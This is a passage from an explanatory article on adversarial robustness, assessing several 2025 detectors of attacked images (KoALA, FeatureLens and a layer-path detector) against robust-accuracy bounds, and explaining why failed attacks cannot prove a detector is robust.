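| Hendrycks and Gimpel, ImageNet | 76% at ℓ∞ 5/255 | 30% | 62.1% at 4/255 |

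The true gaps are probably wider, because the leaderboard figures in most rows are for smaller perturbation budgets. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the robust accuracy of one type of CIFAR-10 network falls from 47% at 8/255 to 11% at 32/255.

The leaderboard has no results for ℓ2 budgets of 1.45 or 2, so it doesn't settle the two worked examples. But a CIFAR-10 classifier that withstands every ℓ2 change up to 1.45 also withstands every ℓ∞ change up to about 6.7/255. Miller and colleagues' results therefore imply a classifier with at least 75% accuracy at 6.7/255, which is close to the best ℓ∞ models. This classifier would also have to withstand much larger changes to a few pixels, so it would still be surprising. The same calculation for Raghuram and colleagues gives 56% at 9.2/255, which current methods might achieve.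 Better classifiers don't make their MNIST result any less doubtful.

Some of the other comparisons are weaker now because the gaps were small and newer classifiers may well have closed them. Feinman and colleagues' detector implied 43% when the best classifier had 36%, and Yu and colleagues' implied 7% when the best classifier had 5%.

Large improvements seem unlikely with current methods. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on 300 million artificial images. They estimate that scaling up to match human accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images would take about 10^30 calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors, and they predict that accuracy would level off near 90%. A detector with robust accuracy well above 90% at 16/255 would imply that a classifier could exceed this limit at 8/255.

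### Detectors from 2025

Newer detectors often have the same weakness as the ones in the audit. *KoALA* (Li and Shoukry, 2025), for example, converts each image into a list of numbers and compares it with a typical list for each class, using two measures of distance. One is sensitive to small changes in many numbers, and the other counts how many numbers differ by more than a threshold. The detector rejects an image if the closest class differs between the two measures.

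Li and Shoukry tested it on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and on 5,000 images from Tiny-ImageNet, for which they used CLIP. They report enough detail to apply Tramèr's check to the basic version:

| Images and ℓ∞ budget | Clean images rejected or mislabelled | Attacked images accepted and mislabelled | Robust accuracy with detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 5.2% | 19.3% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 5.2% | 22.3% | 72.5% |
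| Tiny-ImageNet, 2/255 | 44.1% | 14.6% | 41.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 4/255 | 44.1% | 17.8% | 38.1% |

The CIFAR-10 results at 4/255 are not suspiciously good, because they imply a classifier with 72.5% robust accuracy at 2/255, and Tramèr's comparison classifier already reached 85% there. They are also not very useful, because the best classifier on the leaderboard correctly labels 75.3% of images at 8/255, twice the budget, without rejecting any.

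An extended version of the detector does better. Its published precision and recall imply a robust accuracy with detection of about 93% on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 2/255. However, the same precision and recall imply errors on about 4% of clean images, while another table in the paper gives 13%.

Li and Shoukry also offer a proof that no attack within certain limits can fool both measures if the classes are far enough apart. The detector caught every attacked image that met the proof's conditions, but only 10% of the Tiny-ImageNet images met them at 2/255. A defender also can't check the conditions on an incoming image, because they depend on its true class. The proof has a gap, because one step drops a sum as though it were always positive, when it can be negative.

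They show how attacks aimed at both measures affect an image's features, but don't report separate detection rates for such attacks. The table therefore doesn't show how the detector would perform against an attacker who searches for an image that both measures assign to the same wrong class.

In *FeatureLens*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) calculate 51 statistics from an image's pixels, such as how much fine detail the image contains, and train a small classifier on them to separate clean images from attacked ones. The classifier was right at least 97.8% of the time when the training and test attacks were of the same type, but its accuracy fell as low as 86.2% on types of attack missing from the training data.

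The detector was also tested on images designed to make vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, comply with harmful requests. It was less accurate when the changes were fainter, with an accuracy of 86.8% at an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 and 94.8% at 64/255.

Half of the test images were attacked, which makes these figures look better than they would in practice. If only 100 out of 100,000 images were attacked, and the detector were right 86.8% of the time on both attacked and clean images, it would catch about 87 attacks but also flag about 13,200 clean images. Carlini and Wagner recommended that designers report how many attacks a detector catches when it rejects only 1% of clean images.

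No attack in these tests targeted the detector. Yang and colleagues argue that clean and attacked images are separable in principle, but their proof covers only one clean image and its attacked version at a time, and a line can separate any two different points. A detector needs a single rule that works for all images, including those an attacker has adjusted to have ordinary statistics. Tramèr's check needs a perturbation budget and separate error rates, so it can't be applied to overall accuracy alone.

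A third detector, from *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), tracks an image's features through a network's layers and rejects the image if their path doesn't resemble the usual path for any class. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, it caught about 80% of attacks. Sun and colleagues also used the middle layers to guess the correct labels of rejected images, which raised accuracy on attacked images from about 5% to between 44% and 46%.

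They conclude that ordinary networks have some inherent robustness. But their attack targeted only the network's final output, so it was not designed to disturb the middle layers more than that required. An attack on the whole system might remove most of the improvement.

Other recent work uses stricter tests. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) presents a defence based on differences between the distributions of clean and attacked images, and reports the defence's lowest accuracy under the adaptive attacks tested. USAD, the batch test described earlier, was also tested by its designers against attacks on its statistic.

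### Attackers who do not know the detector

Tests with fixed attacks are still useful if real attackers also use fixed attacks. Some people will copy adversarial images from the internet or run a public tool unchanged. A detector that reliably catches these attacks and rarely rejects clean images may be worth having, especially if it needs little computation.

A detector's success against one attack is a poor guide to its success against another. Li and Shoukry compared their detector with two older ones on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation size of 2/255. Feature squeezing, which compares the network's outputs before and after simplifying an image, caught 100% of the adversarial images from one standard attack, 5% from another and 14% from a third. The other, MagNet, caught 0%, 55% and 72% from the same three attacks, in the same order.

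The limited-knowledge tests suggest that hiding only a detector's parameters gives little protection against attackers who adapt to it. Carlini and Wagner defeated the detector that counts similar training images by using just 5% of the training data, none of which the defender had used. They needed no larger changes to the images than an attacker with full knowledge.

Hiding the type of detector should help more, because the attacker can't easily build a copy. But the type is hard to change if it leaks, and outside researchers can't look for weaknesses in a detector they don't know about.

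A secret detector also has to withstand repeated attempts. If it catches 95% of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker has about an even chance of getting past it within 14 attempts. Real attackers may do better by learning from each rejection. Limiting attempts or tracking similar queries can make repeated attacks harder, but neither helps if the attacker can practise on a similar system.

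### What a failed attack cannot prove

A successful attack proves that a detector has a weakness, but a failed attack may have missed it. When Carlini and Wagner tested a detector based on dropout, it still caught 60% of the images from their first attack designed for it. They found that the attack's objective was hard to optimise, replaced it, and succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attack, the detector would have looked fairly robust against an attacker with perfect knowledge.

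The same problem affects classifiers. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy at 8/255 was 51.3% under a standard 50-step attack but 42.4% under AutoAttack, a set of four different attacks. The first attack missed some of the perturbations that fool the model.

Even if we test more images, we won't know how often a better attack would succeed. If an attack fails on all of 1,000 random images, we can be 95% confident only that the same attack would succeed on fewer than about 0.3% of similar images. Since finding an adversarial perturbation is NP-complete, there may be no fast attack that always finds one when it exists.

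Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit that a better attack can lower. This also applies to the RobustBench results, which come from AutoAttack. If those classifiers are weaker than they appear, the detectors in the audit imply an even larger breakthrough.

A certificate gives a lower limit on a system's robust accuracy. When this is close to the upper limit found by attacks, the two limits show how robust the system is. If a detector has no certificate, repeated failed attacks can make its robustness more plausible, particularly if independent researchers with full access have tried hard to break it. These failures do not prove that its robust accuracy is above zero.
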